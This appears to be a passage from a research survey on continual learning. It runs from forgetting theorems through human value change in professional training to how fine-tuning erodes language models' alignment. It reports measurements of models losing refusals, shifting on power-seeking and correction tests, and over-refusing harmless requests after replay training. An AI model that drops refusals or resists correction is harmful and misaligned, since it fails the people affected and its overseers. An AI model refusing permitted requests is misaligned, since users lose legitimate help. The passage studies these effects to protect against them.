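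These results are consistent with the ideal learner's shrinking memory. In linear regression, the remaining solutions always form a line, plane or similar flat surface, which has a short description. Chen and colleagues constructed their set of rules so that the remaining solutions have no short description.

### When forgetting stays small

A learner trained in the ordinary way carries forward only its current weights. Peng and colleagues cite a proof by Evron and others that such a learner can forget catastrophically in the worst case, even in linear regression where a single solution fits every task. Other results identify conditions under which it forgets little.

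*On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026) analyzes a network with one hidden layer that learns to classify clusters of points. The clusters for different tasks lie in perpendicular directions, so the tasks overlap only through random noise. With enough examples, a wide enough layer and not too many training steps, forgetting becomes as small as desired without any method to prevent it. More data for later tasks also reduces forgetting of earlier ones, since the noise averages out.

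These conditions are sufficient but far from practical. For inputs with d dimensions and K tasks, the width in their theorem grows as d⁸K⁴. With ten dimensions and five tasks, that is about 60 billion hidden units, ignoring constants. Taheri and colleagues also report that experiments disagree about whether width helps in practice. Some found that wider networks always forget less, but others found that the advantage disappears if training continues until the error stops falling. Their own results support a benefit from width when training stops early, while the weights are still close to where they started.

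Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, derived limits that don't depend on the network's design. Their limit on how much the error on old training examples can rise has two parts. The first is smaller if changes that reduce error on the new task also tend to reduce error on the old ones. The second depends on the learning rate. The table gives the size of the second part for the first of ten tasks with 100 steps each, in units that depend on how steep and curved the error is. The last column sums the learning rates over the tenth task to show how much the network can still change.

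| Learning rate | Contribution to the limit on forgetting | Total learning rate in the tenth task |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 900 | 100 |
| Falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, restarting with each task | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| Falls the same way without restarting | 0.009 | 0.1 |

A learning rate that never restarts gives by far the strongest guarantee against forgetting, but it leaves the network barely able to learn the tenth task. The guarantees are upper limits on forgetting, so a large value doesn't mean the network will forget.

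*Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (Javidnia, 2026) instead measures how much of a new lesson can coexist with protected behavior. The compatibility score is the squared length of the part of the desired weight change that leaves the protected behavior unchanged, divided by the squared length of the whole change. In the two-weight network, the new item calls for a change along (1, 0). The part of that change along the free direction (1, −1) has half the squared length of the whole, so the score is 0.5. Once the network has to protect both items, the third item scores 0.

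Javidnia started with identical networks and varied this score while holding constant how much they could have learned without protection. More compatible lessons produced more lasting learning in both image and text networks. The score's definition already suggests this result, but the experiments show that it holds even when the free directions are only approximate.

### The impossibility triangle

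Cheng claims that no learner that updates its weights task by task can combine zero forgetting, learning without old data, and a fixed number of parameters. He calls this an impossibility triangle. Suppose the parameters can hold C bits and each of K independent tasks needs at least R bits of its own. Together the tasks need at least K·R bits, and once that exceeds C, the learner has to lose some of what it has learned.

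The counting argument holds for an unlimited series of independent tasks, but it depends only on the learner's fixed size. A learner that saw all the data at once would run out of capacity at the same point. A hypernetwork, which Cheng says escapes the triangle, would also run out, because the network that generates the weights has a fixed number of parameters too. Replay with a fixed buffer only postpones the limit.

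The count also doesn't explain forgetting in small experiments. Cheng suggests that elastic weight consolidation failed on his five tasks with digits because they had already exhausted the network's capacity. But the network had about 235,000 parameters, or 7.5 million bits at 32 bits each, and replay reached 85.9% accuracy with the same network design.

He also makes a stronger claim about context signals, which tell a network what task it is doing:

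forgetting ≥ (1 − context capacity / bits needed to identify the task) × maximum forgetting

Context capacity is the amount of information that the signal can pass to the weights. If it is zero, the formula predicts maximum forgetting, whatever the training method. Cheng's own results contradict this. All the methods below had an estimated context capacity of zero:

| Method | Forgetting |
|---|---|
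| No protection | 97.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 54.8% |
| Replay | 12.5% |
| CFlow, which ignored its context signal | 6.1% |

Cheng counts any forgetting from 6% to 97% as catastrophic and concludes that his theory predicts the results perfectly. His proof also mistakenly omits a "−1" that makes the bound weaker. With that term restored, the formula predicts forgetting of at least two-thirds of the maximum for five tasks, but three of the five methods still forgot less than that.

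The deeper problem is the proof's assumption that weights are wrong for a task unless they identify it. The same weights can suit several tasks, as (0, 1) does for the old and new items. The learner needs a signal of which task it faces when the same input has different correct answers in different tasks, as in Skriloff's experiment.

### What follows for values

None of these theorems mentions values, so the rest of this section is an inference from them and not something their authors proved.

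The counting argument applies only if there is an unlimited supply of independent things to remember. Skills and facts may come close to that, but a person or a developer could choose a fixed set of commitments. A hundred commitments of 10,000 bits each would take a million bits, however many skills the learner goes on to acquire. The drawers needed so much memory because the learner couldn't know which details would matter later, and choosing the commitments in advance removes that uncertainty. Finite memory therefore doesn't rule out keeping a fixed set of values while learning without end, although the learner would eventually have to forget some of its skills.

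Someone has to state the commitments in a form the learner can check. Knoblauch and colleagues' theorems work with any yes-or-no test, but they guarantee only what the test measures. An honesty test that checked only for false statements would pass a nurse who misleads her patients by leaving things out.

The commitments also have to hold in cases that nobody listed, and replay and gradient projection don't protect them there. Chen and colleagues cover unseen cases, but only those drawn from the same distribution as a task's training examples. For example, a nurse's first chance to hide a serious mistake without being seen may be unlike anything she has practiced.

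Finally, a learner may have too little capacity to keep a commitment while learning a new task. In the two-weight network, let x1 = 1 mean that the nurse made a mistake, x2 = 1 that the patient came to harm, and an output of 1 that she tells the patient about a mistake. The old item is her commitment to admit a mistake that caused harm. Her new hospital teaches her that she need not report a harmless mistake (the new item), and that she has nothing to confess when a patient comes to harm through no mistake of hers (the third item). These lessons are compatible with her commitment, but the network can only add up its two weights, so it can't fit all three items exactly. A learner in this position could give up a value that a slightly larger network could have kept.

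Deciding whether a commitment and a new task can coexist is NP-hard in general, according to Knoblauch and colleagues, and failing to find suitable weights doesn't prove that none exist. With the compromise at (1/3, 1/3), a readout with a threshold of 0.5 still makes all three decisions correctly. But the output for admitting a harmful mistake is now only 1/6 above the threshold, down from 1/2, so less further training would reverse that decision.

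If a supervisor instead tells the nurse to stay silent about harmful mistakes, she faces contradictory demands that extra capacity can't reconcile. A context signal could let her meet both, but she would then be honest at only one hospital.

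## How professional training changes people's values

Trainee doctors, lawyers and police officers spend years learning new skills among people who reward some priorities and ignore others. Their training is therefore a natural place to check whether learning new skills can damage older values. Researchers have followed such trainees using questionnaires and games played for money. They found some changes in their values, but many of the differences between professions exist before training starts.

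### How much adults' values change anyway

Much of this research uses Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include benevolence, power, conformity and self-direction (independence in thought and action). The theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, by Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, describes how the Schwartz Value Survey measures these values. People rate items such as "authority (the right to lead or command)" as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Some people give everything a high rating, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from their score for each value. The adjusted score measures how far someone puts that value ahead of their others.

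A group's values can change in two ways. The average can move, which researchers call mean-level change, or people's ranking within the group can change, so that those who once cared about power more than their peers no longer do. Researchers measure how well the ranking holds, called rank-order stability, with a correlation, where 1 means that everyone kept their place. If half a class becomes more ambitious and the other half becomes less ambitious by the same amount, the average stays the same but the ranking can change.

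Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people initially aged 20 to 28. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores on each value averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone in the upper half on a value has about a 74% chance of still being there after the first four years. Some of the movement is noise in the questionnaire, so people's values are probably steadier than their scores. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, also found that value priorities were highly stable over three years in a national sample of 3,962 adults. The exception was women's conservation values (tradition, conformity and security), which became less stable after age 50.

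Following the same people over time is a better way to study how training changes values than comparing older and younger members of a profession. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and found clear differences in values between generations (*Individual and generational value change in an adult population*). A senior surgeon's values may therefore differ from a student's because she was born earlier, regardless of how her training affected her.

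### Do trainees arrive with the values already?

A profession can also end up with distinctive values without changing anyone's values. People apply for work that suits them, employers pick applicants who fit, and those who don't fit leave. Suppose half of 100 recruits rate self-direction at 6 and the other half rate it at 4. If 20 of the recruits who rated it 6 quit, the average falls from 5 to 4.75, though nobody's rating has changed.

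Bardi and colleagues tried to separate this self-selection from socialization, in which people acquire the values that a new setting favors. They measured people's values soon after a voluntary life change and again later.

| Group | People | Time followed | Fit at the start | Later change toward the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police trainees in England | 39 | 9 months | Valued conformity and power more than the public did, and self-direction less | None found |
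| Psychology and business students in England | 131 and 65 | Start of first year to start of third | Psychology students valued benevolence and universalism (concern for all people) more, and power less | None on average |
| Polish migrants to Britain | 151 | 18 months | Differed from people in Poland in the same direction as people in Britain did, on six of eight values | Overall profile moved closer to Britain's |

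The students' values differed even before university. Among 107 prospective students surveyed 8 to 11 months before their courses began, those who planned to study business rated power 1.29 points higher than those who planned to study psychology.

The police result is weaker than it looks. A sample of 39 is large enough to detect a shift of about half a standard deviation but could easily miss a smaller one. The trainees and the public also filled in different questionnaires, so some of the gap at the start may come from the wording. Individual trainees' security scores also moved in ways the average doesn't show, since their scores at the start hardly predicted their scores nine months later (a correlation of 0.12). Bardi and colleagues suggest that the job pushes people both towards and away from valuing security, because officers protect public order but put themselves in danger.

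The migrants' self-direction rose past the British average, so something other than fitting in may have caused the increase. Bardi and colleagues think the migrants' values changed more because more of their lives changed. A police trainee who values independence can still pursue it at home with the same friends, while a migrant has a new job, language and social circle all at once.

Military training that includes living on the premises should then have more effect than a course people go home from. Consistent with this, Bardi and colleagues cite a study by Jackson and others in which less agreeable people were more likely to choose military service and became even less agreeable after joining. But agreeableness is a personality trait measured partly by questions about behavior, so new routines could lower the score without changing a person's values. Gatto and others found that new police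 recruits were more prejudiced against prisoners than the public was, and that officers with a year's training were more prejudiced than the recruits. The recruits and officers were different people, so the difference between them may exist because less prejudiced recruits were more likely to leave.

### Does studying economics make people selfish?

The long argument about economics students involves the same confusion between selection and training. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each player received $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received $3 and the other nothing. Defecting therefore pays more whatever the other player does, yet both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

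Economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. Men defected more often than women, but a gap of about 17 percentage points remained after Frank and colleagues allowed for sex, year of study and the rules of the game. The rules mattered a great deal:

| Students | Economics majors who defected | Others who defected |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed to promise cooperation | 28.6% | 25.9% |
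| Not allowed to promise | 71.8% | 47.3% |
| Not allowed to promise, first two years of college | 73.7% | 53.7% |
| Not allowed to promise, last two years of college | 70.0% | 40.2% |

The last two rows are some of the evidence that training has an effect. Other students seem to grow more cooperative as they move through college, while economics majors don't. But these rows also compare different students, and people who stay in economics into their final years may have been less cooperative to begin with.

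Frank and colleagues asked the same students at the start and end of a semester whether they would report a billing error in their favor, or return a lost envelope containing $100. Shifts toward less honest answers were most common in an economics class that stressed the prisoner's dilemma, less common in an economics class that stressed it less, and least common in an astronomy class. Frank and colleagues call their evidence on training "clearly less compelling" than their evidence that economists differ from other people.

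The survey also measured only what students said they would do. Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) suggests that a course might make people more willing to admit to selfish motives without changing how they act. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) made a similar objection to Frank's team in the subtitle of *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*: "Watch what we do, not what we say or how ...".

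Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, surveyed 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst at the start and end of a semester, using questions and games with real money. The students were taking one of four intermediate microeconomics courses or a nutrition course. The researchers compared how much each group changed, to account for initial differences between them. The economics students started out slightly less generous and much more favorable to markets, but the courses had no discernible effect on how selfish they were or expected others to be. Girardi (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, mentions one possible exception, that economics students may have become less opposed to a highly restrictive statement about immigration.

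This is fairly good evidence that a semester of standard theory doesn't make students more selfish, but it is weaker evidence about a whole degree. Students in an intermediate course have usually taken an introductory one, so their first exposure to the subject could already have changed them. The honesty surveys seemed to show an effect of this kind.

### Changes during law and medical school

Studies of law students report changes in the same people over time, which selection can't explain. For *Does legal education have undermining effects on law students?* (2004), Kennon Sheldon and Lawrence Krieger followed students through three years at a public law school. During the first year, the students' intrinsic motivation fell, meaning that they did less for interest or enjoyment. They came to care more about appearance and less about community service. Their well-being also dropped sharply,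 and this drop was correlated with the other changes. The declines persisted through the second and third years, and the basic first-year pattern also appeared at a private law school.

The replication makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't establish that legal training was the cause, because the researchers didn't follow a matched set of people outside law school over the same period for either group. The students also started out happier than a comparison sample of undergraduates. People who have just won a place at law school may be at a high point, and some of the fall could be a return to normal. That explains the change in their mood better than the change in their interest in community service.

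In medicine, the best-known evidence concerns empathy. Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues gave 456 students at Jefferson Medical College a questionnaire on arrival and at the end of each year. *The devil is in the third year* (2009) reports that scores held steady for two years, then fell significantly in the third, and that the decline lasted until graduation. The drop came just as the training turned to patient care, which the blog post *Eroding empathy* (2009) calls "ironic but intuitive". Only 121 students, about a quarter, identified themselves on all five questionnaires, so the year-by-year record of individuals comes from a minority who may not be typical.

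*Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Colliver, Conlee and colleagues, 2010) reexamined this line of research and reached the conclusion in its title. The size of the decline matters because a difference can be statistically significant and still too small for a patient to notice. Later results have been mixed. Researchers at Cambridge surveyed medical students repeatedly over four years with a more general empathy questionnaire and reported that empathy was stable, in *Stability of empathy among undergraduate medical students*. The University of Chicago's *Study challenges perception that empathy erodes during medical school* describes another challenge, from social neuroscientists.

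In 2020, Hojat's team published a much larger study, which surveyed more than 10,000 students at nearly 50 medical schools, according to The Hospitalist. Thomas Jefferson University's *Medical Students Become Less Empathic Toward Patients Throughout Medical School* presents the result as a change over time, but the study was cross-sectional, meaning it compared students in different years of school at a single point in time. Its large sample therefore doesn't rule out preexisting differences between the classes.

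Some medical students probably report less empathy after they start working in clinics. ENTtoday (2012) describes a review of two decades of studies, none of which documented an overall rise in empathy. Two found a rise in the early years that reversed once students entered clinical practice. It is still unclear how large the fall is and whether it happens at most schools.

### Why training might change values

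One explanation is the hidden curriculum, the lessons students take from how senior colleagues behave rather than from lectures and written codes. A student may hear in class that patients deserve the truth, then watch an admired doctor avoid a hard conversation and suffer no consequences. For a learner that learns from feedback, the doctor's example could easily outweigh what was taught in class.

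Another explanation is strain. The review that ENTtoday describes names distress, burnout and depression as major causes of declining empathy, and lists mistreatment by superiors as a source of stress. The third-year fall at Jefferson fits both explanations, since students meet the wards' workload and the wards' role models at the same time. A study reported in Bioethics Today's *One of medical school's lessons* helps a little to distinguish between them. It found that vicarious empathy, which is feeling what another person feels, dropped after the first year as well as the third. The researchers suggest that stress and anxiety may have caused the first drop. Role models are a less likely cause, since most first-year students have had little chance to copy senior doctors at work.

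If either explanation is right, a school should be able to reduce the effect. At Robert Wood Johnson Medical School, 209 third-year students were required to join a program in which they blogged about their clinical work, talked through upsetting events and discussed fiction and film. *Humanism at heart* reports no significant decline in their empathy, while Clinical Correlations' *Does Medical School Erode Student Empathy?* says that the program raised their scores. Neither claim shows that the program worked, because every student took it and there was no comparison group. Their empathy might not have declined even without the program, as was apparently the case for the Cambridge students.

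Rewards could also shift priorities. In Sheldon and Krieger's study, the students with the most intrinsic motivation earned the highest grades, and high grades then predicted a shift toward lucrative careers and away from service. The students who had come to law school for reasons other than money may therefore have faced the strongest temptation to pursue it. Krieger (2011), in *The Most Ethical of People, the Least Ethical of People*, puts more of the blame on the teaching. He argues that its style of intellectual training and its competitive, adversarial model can hinder or even reverse students' growth into mature people who act on their own values and feel connected to others. This argument goes well beyond the changes he and Sheldon measured.

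People may also adjust their values to fit the profession they expect to enter. Bardi and colleagues found no average change in psychology students' values, but students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to value power more (a standardized coefficient of 0.32, where 0 means no relation). Those considering a money-making career had come to value benevolence less (−0.19). It is unclear from the data whether the career plans changed the students' values or the reverse.

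*Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways an economics course could affect students' values. Students might copy the self-interested person in their textbooks, or use the theory to excuse behavior they were already tempted by. Or they might lower their standards to relieve the discomfort of having fallen short of them, which psychologists call reducing cognitive dissonance. The last could apply in any profession. For example, a nurse who has hidden a mistake can ease her conscience by deciding that such mistakes don't matter much.

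### Lost, reordered or only expressed less

A lower adjusted score can mean that a person has come to care less about something, or more about something else. Suppose a nurse rates honesty at 6, helping others at 5 and ambition at 1. Subtracting her average of 4 gives adjusted scores of 2, 1 and −3. After a few years in a competitive hospital, she rates ambition at 4 and the other two as before. Her average is now 5, and her adjusted scores are 1, 0 and −1. Her adjusted score for honesty has dropped by a point, although her rating of it hasn't changed. The real survey has many more items, so one change would move the average less, but the adjustment works the same way. If she came to care one point less about everything, her adjusted scores would stay the same.

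This fits a theory in which values matter mainly when they compete. Across four longitudinal studies, *The structure of intraindividual value change* found that when one value becomes more important to a person, compatible values rise slightly and conflicting ones fall. The law students' results look like such a reordering, since they came to value appearance more and community service less. A reordering can be as serious for a patient or client as the loss of a value. For example, a nurse who still rates honesty at 6 may act on it less often after coming to rate ambition almost as highly.

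In other cases the value seems to remain intact but guide behavior in fewer situations. Economics majors who could promise to cooperate defected hardly more often than anyone else. Whatever made them different affected what they did when nobody had promised anything, but not their willingness to keep a promise. This resembles the gated network that gives the right answer only when the right gate is open.

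The article in Clinical Correlations argues that medical students keep their empathy but struggle to communicate it. Empathy questionnaires can't confirm this. Hojat defines empathy as understanding a patient's experience, being able to communicate that understanding, and intending to help. Only the intention to help is a value in the sense used here. A student who has become worse at reading patients and one who has stopped wanting to help them could get the same total score.

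Checking whether a value recovers after training would help to show whether it was lost or only suppressed. In the two-weight network, an overwritten answer stays wrong after the training stops, but in the gated version the right answer returns as soon as the gate switches back. If doctors' empathy came back after a few months of normal hours, without retraining, exhaustion had probably been suppressing it. If it came back only with retraining, fast relearning would suggest that some of it had survived, as it did for the networks that quickly relearned what they seemed to have forgotten. But the Jefferson study stopped at graduation and the law study at the end of the third year, so neither shows whether the declines outlasted school.

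These studies recorded answers on questionnaires and choices in games. They didn't observe synapses, so they don't show that learning a profession overwrote the connections behind a value. Interference is one of several possible causes, and some of the others aren't failures of memory. *Dual Route to value change* points out that values are partly a matter of choice, since people can decide how important something is to them. For example, a medical student might score lower on an empathy scale because she has concluded that some detachment makes her a better doctor.

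## What further training does to a language model's values

Studies of trainees rarely have a good comparison group, because researchers can't observe how the same law student would have turned out without law school. With a language model, they can train one copy on a new skill, leave another unchanged, and ask both the same questions. Before release, developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth and accept correction, which they call alignment. Alignment drift is a change in these behaviors caused by further training on a new task.

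### How deployed models learn new skills

Most language models do not learn from their conversations with users. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, developers freeze a leading model's weights when they deploy it, so praising the model in a chat does not change the weights. When such a model seems to remember a user, it is drawing on notes stored in a separate database. Freezing also protects the model's values, since users could otherwise teach it to be racist or make it forget its earlier training.

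Models therefore gain new skills mostly in training rounds. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, write that most providers train on fixed datasets and release new models every few months. Some also let customers train adapters on their own data, as Google does for its Gemini models. Between rounds, a model can use whatever is in its context, the text it is given while it works, including search results and documents. Inc. Russia lists web search, external databases and model updates as the current ways to refresh a model's knowledge, and says an update can cost up to millions of dollars.

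Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, is an exception. It learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, and its developers complete a cycle of deployment and data collection every 1.5 to 2 hours. Behdin and colleagues think more systems should learn this way when they still receive a usable reward and face a world too complex to learn in advance.

Models that change their own weights are still a research subject. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them and improved its accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 6.6 percentage points. Three smaller versions either made no edits or made edits that broke them. Nobody seems to have replicated the result.

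### Fifteen aspects of alignment, before and after

Elcock, Shen and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026). They trained copies of four aligned Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on either mathematics or programming. They then tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, stereotyping, willingness to accept correction and interest in gaining power.

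They compared two main ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce reference solutions word by word. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it writes its own solutions, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Four models and 15 aspects give 60 scores, each averaged over the two subjects:

| Change from the original model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
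|---|---|---|
| Average size of the shift, in percentage points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Scores that clearly shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Scores equivalent to the original, within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Scores too uncertain to classify | 10 | 10 |

After supervised training, 28 of the 60 scores improved, 30 worsened and two did not change. The changes ranged from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18, and the result on one of the narrower tests behind the scores fell by almost 68 points. A small average shift can therefore hide the near-complete loss of one behavior. Safety, factual accuracy and the group of aspects that includes accepting correction were often among the most affected.

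Only the largest model shifted clearly after reinforcement learning. It became better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it also made up more facts.

One likely reason for the smaller drift is that reinforcement learning builds on answers the model already gives. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions, and training weights each one by

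(its score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If four of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Once all 16 are correct, they all score the same and the problem no longer changes the model. Supervised training keeps moving the model toward the reference solution's wording, even if the model can already solve the problem in its own way.

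The comparison also favored reinforcement learning in other ways that could account for part of the gap. Supervised training used a learning rate two to four times as high and about twice as many steps, and only reinforcement learning included a small penalty for departing from the original model. Elcock and colleagues also trained each combination of model, method and subject only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

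Several of the tests resemble the questionnaires that trainee doctors and lawyers fill in. To measure interest in power or self-preservation, for example, the researchers compared how likely the model was to choose each of two written answers. A shift on such a test means that the model expresses a different preference, but it may or may not act differently on a real task.

The researchers also tested the models at intermediate points in training. During supervised training on mathematics, one model's instruction-following score had fallen 7.4 points by the first test and 11.8 points by the end. Some behaviors, such as sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users against the evidence), got worse early and then partly recovered. But the model's internal activity kept moving away from the original during the recovery, so the model had not simply returned to its earlier state.

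To study this internal change, the team collected pairs of examples with opposite behaviors, such as a power-seeking choice and a neutral one, and measured how far apart the two kinds were in the model's internal activity. Supervised training reduced this distance for some behaviors, especially refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning largely preserved it. Changes in distance correlated with changes in behavior, with coefficients ranging in absolute value from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. A developer might therefore be able to detect drift by measuring a model's internal activity. However, the correlations come from repeated measurements of a few small models, and a detector that works on those could fail on others.

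### Holding a model to its earlier answers

Elcock and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to supervised training for departing from the original model's outputs:

total error = error on new task + β × KL divergence

A language model gives each possible next word a probability. The KL divergence compares the trained model's probabilities with the original's:

KL divergence = Σ new probability × log(new probability / original probability)

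Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and the original refuses with probability 0.99. The divergence is 0.04 if the trained model refuses with probability 0.95, and 1.6 if that probability falls to 0.5. The penalty is therefore slight for small departures and grows quickly for larger ones, and β sets how much it counts against the new task.

The table gives the results for two of the models, using 112 of the narrower scores:

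| Penalty strength β | Average shift (points) | Scores that clearly shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the average shift, but it also cancelled improvements, because it measures only how far the model has moved, not whether it improved. If mathematics training happens to make a model more truthful, the penalty pulls it back toward being less truthful.

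The penalty's effect also depends on which inputs are used to compare the two models. Elcock and colleagues used the new training problems, so nothing directly held the model to its old answers to dangerous requests. In the two-weight network, the old item's output still falls from 1 to 0.75 if the penalty preserves only the original answer to the new item and has the same weight as the new task's error. Holding the network to its original answer to the old item prevents this drop, as replay did.

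In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit from a KL penalty. They trained three models on four harmless tasks in turn and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. With the penalty, the rate fell only from 36.7% to 33.5% in one model and from 44.2% to 43.6% in another, and it rose from 16.6% to 17.8% in the third. The penalty may have been too weak, since the weakest one that Elcock and colleagues tried also had little effect. The two studies also measured different things, and a penalty that reduces the average drift over many behaviors might still let refusals weaken.

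Distillation similarly uses outputs as a guide, training one model to reproduce those of another, called the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher can be an earlier version of the same model. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating an 8-billion-parameter model that had to learn to use software tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. Only self-distillation with supervised training left the model at or above its starting level in all three.

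But the distillation methods had trouble replacing outdated facts, a failure the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning adapted better to changed facts, although it was sensitive to unreliable rewards. The experiments covered only skills and facts, but using distillation to preserve a value would presumably make that value harder to correct.

### Refusals lost to harmless data

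Training a language model on school mathematics can weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 examples of how to handle requests. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then trained the model on 5,000 school mathematics problems. Afterwards it complied with 66% of the harmful requests in their tests, as judged by another model.

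The team repeated the training with several methods from research on continual learning. Dark experience replay retrained the model on stored safety examples, equal to 5% of the new data, and A-GEM checked its updates against such examples. Elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting did not store any examples. The team's version of Learning without Forgetting kept the activity in the model's last internal layer, as measured on the new data, close to what it was before the training.

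| Method | Complied with harmful requests after mathematics | Mathematics problems solved | Complied with harmful requests after programming | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
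| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

Dark experience replay almost eliminated the damage but lowered scores by 2.8 points in mathematics and 1.8 in programming. Elastic weight consolidation left the model complying with nearly half of the harmful requests after mathematics training, and with less than half of the programming skill that ordinary training produced. The method's importance values can be too low for the weights behind confident answers, which might explain the lost refusals, but Alssum and colleagues did not test this.

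A-GEM did far better here than in the photograph test by Buzzega and colleagues, perhaps because that test required the network to tell old classes from new ones. A language model can easily tell an arithmetic problem from a dangerous request, so stopping the new training from undoing the old may be enough.

Some of the apparent safety comes from refusing too much. In a further test with deliberately corrupted training data, dark experience replay still kept compliance with harmful requests low, but the model also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The rate was 1.3% after ordinary training and 3.0% with Learning without Forgetting. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests, so developers need to test both harmful and harmless requests to know whether a value has survived.

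Alssum and colleagues attribute the damage to catastrophic forgetting. The success of replay fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because practicing refusals should help no matter what weakened them. The 66% figure is a poor guide to today's leading models, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and this version had learned its refusals from one small dataset immediately before the mathematics training.

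How often the model complied with harmful requests depended heavily on the subject of the new training. After learning to label film reviews as positive or negative, the same model complied with only 6.2% of harmful requests, even without protection.

### Which examples do the damage

Bach and colleagues asked whether a few training examples cause most of the drift. For each example, they calculated the length of the gradient, which measures how strongly training on that example changes the model's weights. From 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, they selected the 3,000 with the longest gradients, 3,000 near the middle and 3,000 at random. They then trained copies of two models on each set.

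| Model | Harmful requests complied with before training | After examples with long gradients | After random examples | After examples with middling gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

The examples that did the damage had innocent content. Many called for answers of only a few words, while an aligned model tends to answer at length. Apparently a mismatch in style can be enough to disrupt a model's refusals. But the film reviews in the study by Alssum and colleagues also called for very short answers, and training on them did much less damage than training on mathematics. Perhaps a model that has learned to reply "positive" or "negative" sometimes gives the same useless reply to a dangerous request, which would count as safe.

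The researchers turned the finding into a method. At each step, the model trains only on the fifth of the examples whose gradients are closest to the median, after a first filter has removed those with unusually high or low errors. They tested it on the sequence of four tasks, and averaged compliance with harmful requests over the stages of training:

| Model | Ordinary training | Random selection | Selection by gradient |
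|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion) | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Random selection helped only a little, so the benefit doesn't come only from training on less data. Capping the size of each update also did little, which suggests the choice of examples matters more than the size of the steps. Average task performance was about the same as with ordinary training, or better. The method needs no stored safety examples, but it requires 51% more computation, and the results varied widely between stages.

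This kind of selection protects old behavior by leaving out the training examples that would change the model most. When the researchers chose examples with the shortest gradients, compliance with harmful requests fell further, but the models learned the tasks slightly less well. The method would also tend to leave out examples that correct a bad value, since the model's answers to them are far from the right ones and should therefore produce long gradients.

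A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, in a stage called pretraining, and then learns how to behave from a much smaller set of examples, in a stage called alignment. Ji and colleagues theorized in 2024 that a dataset's pull on a model grows with the dataset's size, so further training of almost any kind tends to let the pretrained behavior return. Bach and colleagues build on this theory and suspect that examples with large gradients pull a model back toward its state before alignment.

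Their measurements give this some support. After training on examples with long gradients, Qwen 2.5's outputs were closer to the pretrained model's than after training on examples with medium-length gradients (a divergence of 0.14 against 0.18) and further from the aligned model's (0.25 against 0.17). In parts of the final layer, the long gradients also pointed slightly more toward the pretrained weights. The researchers found no such effect in the middle layers and call this analysis preliminary.

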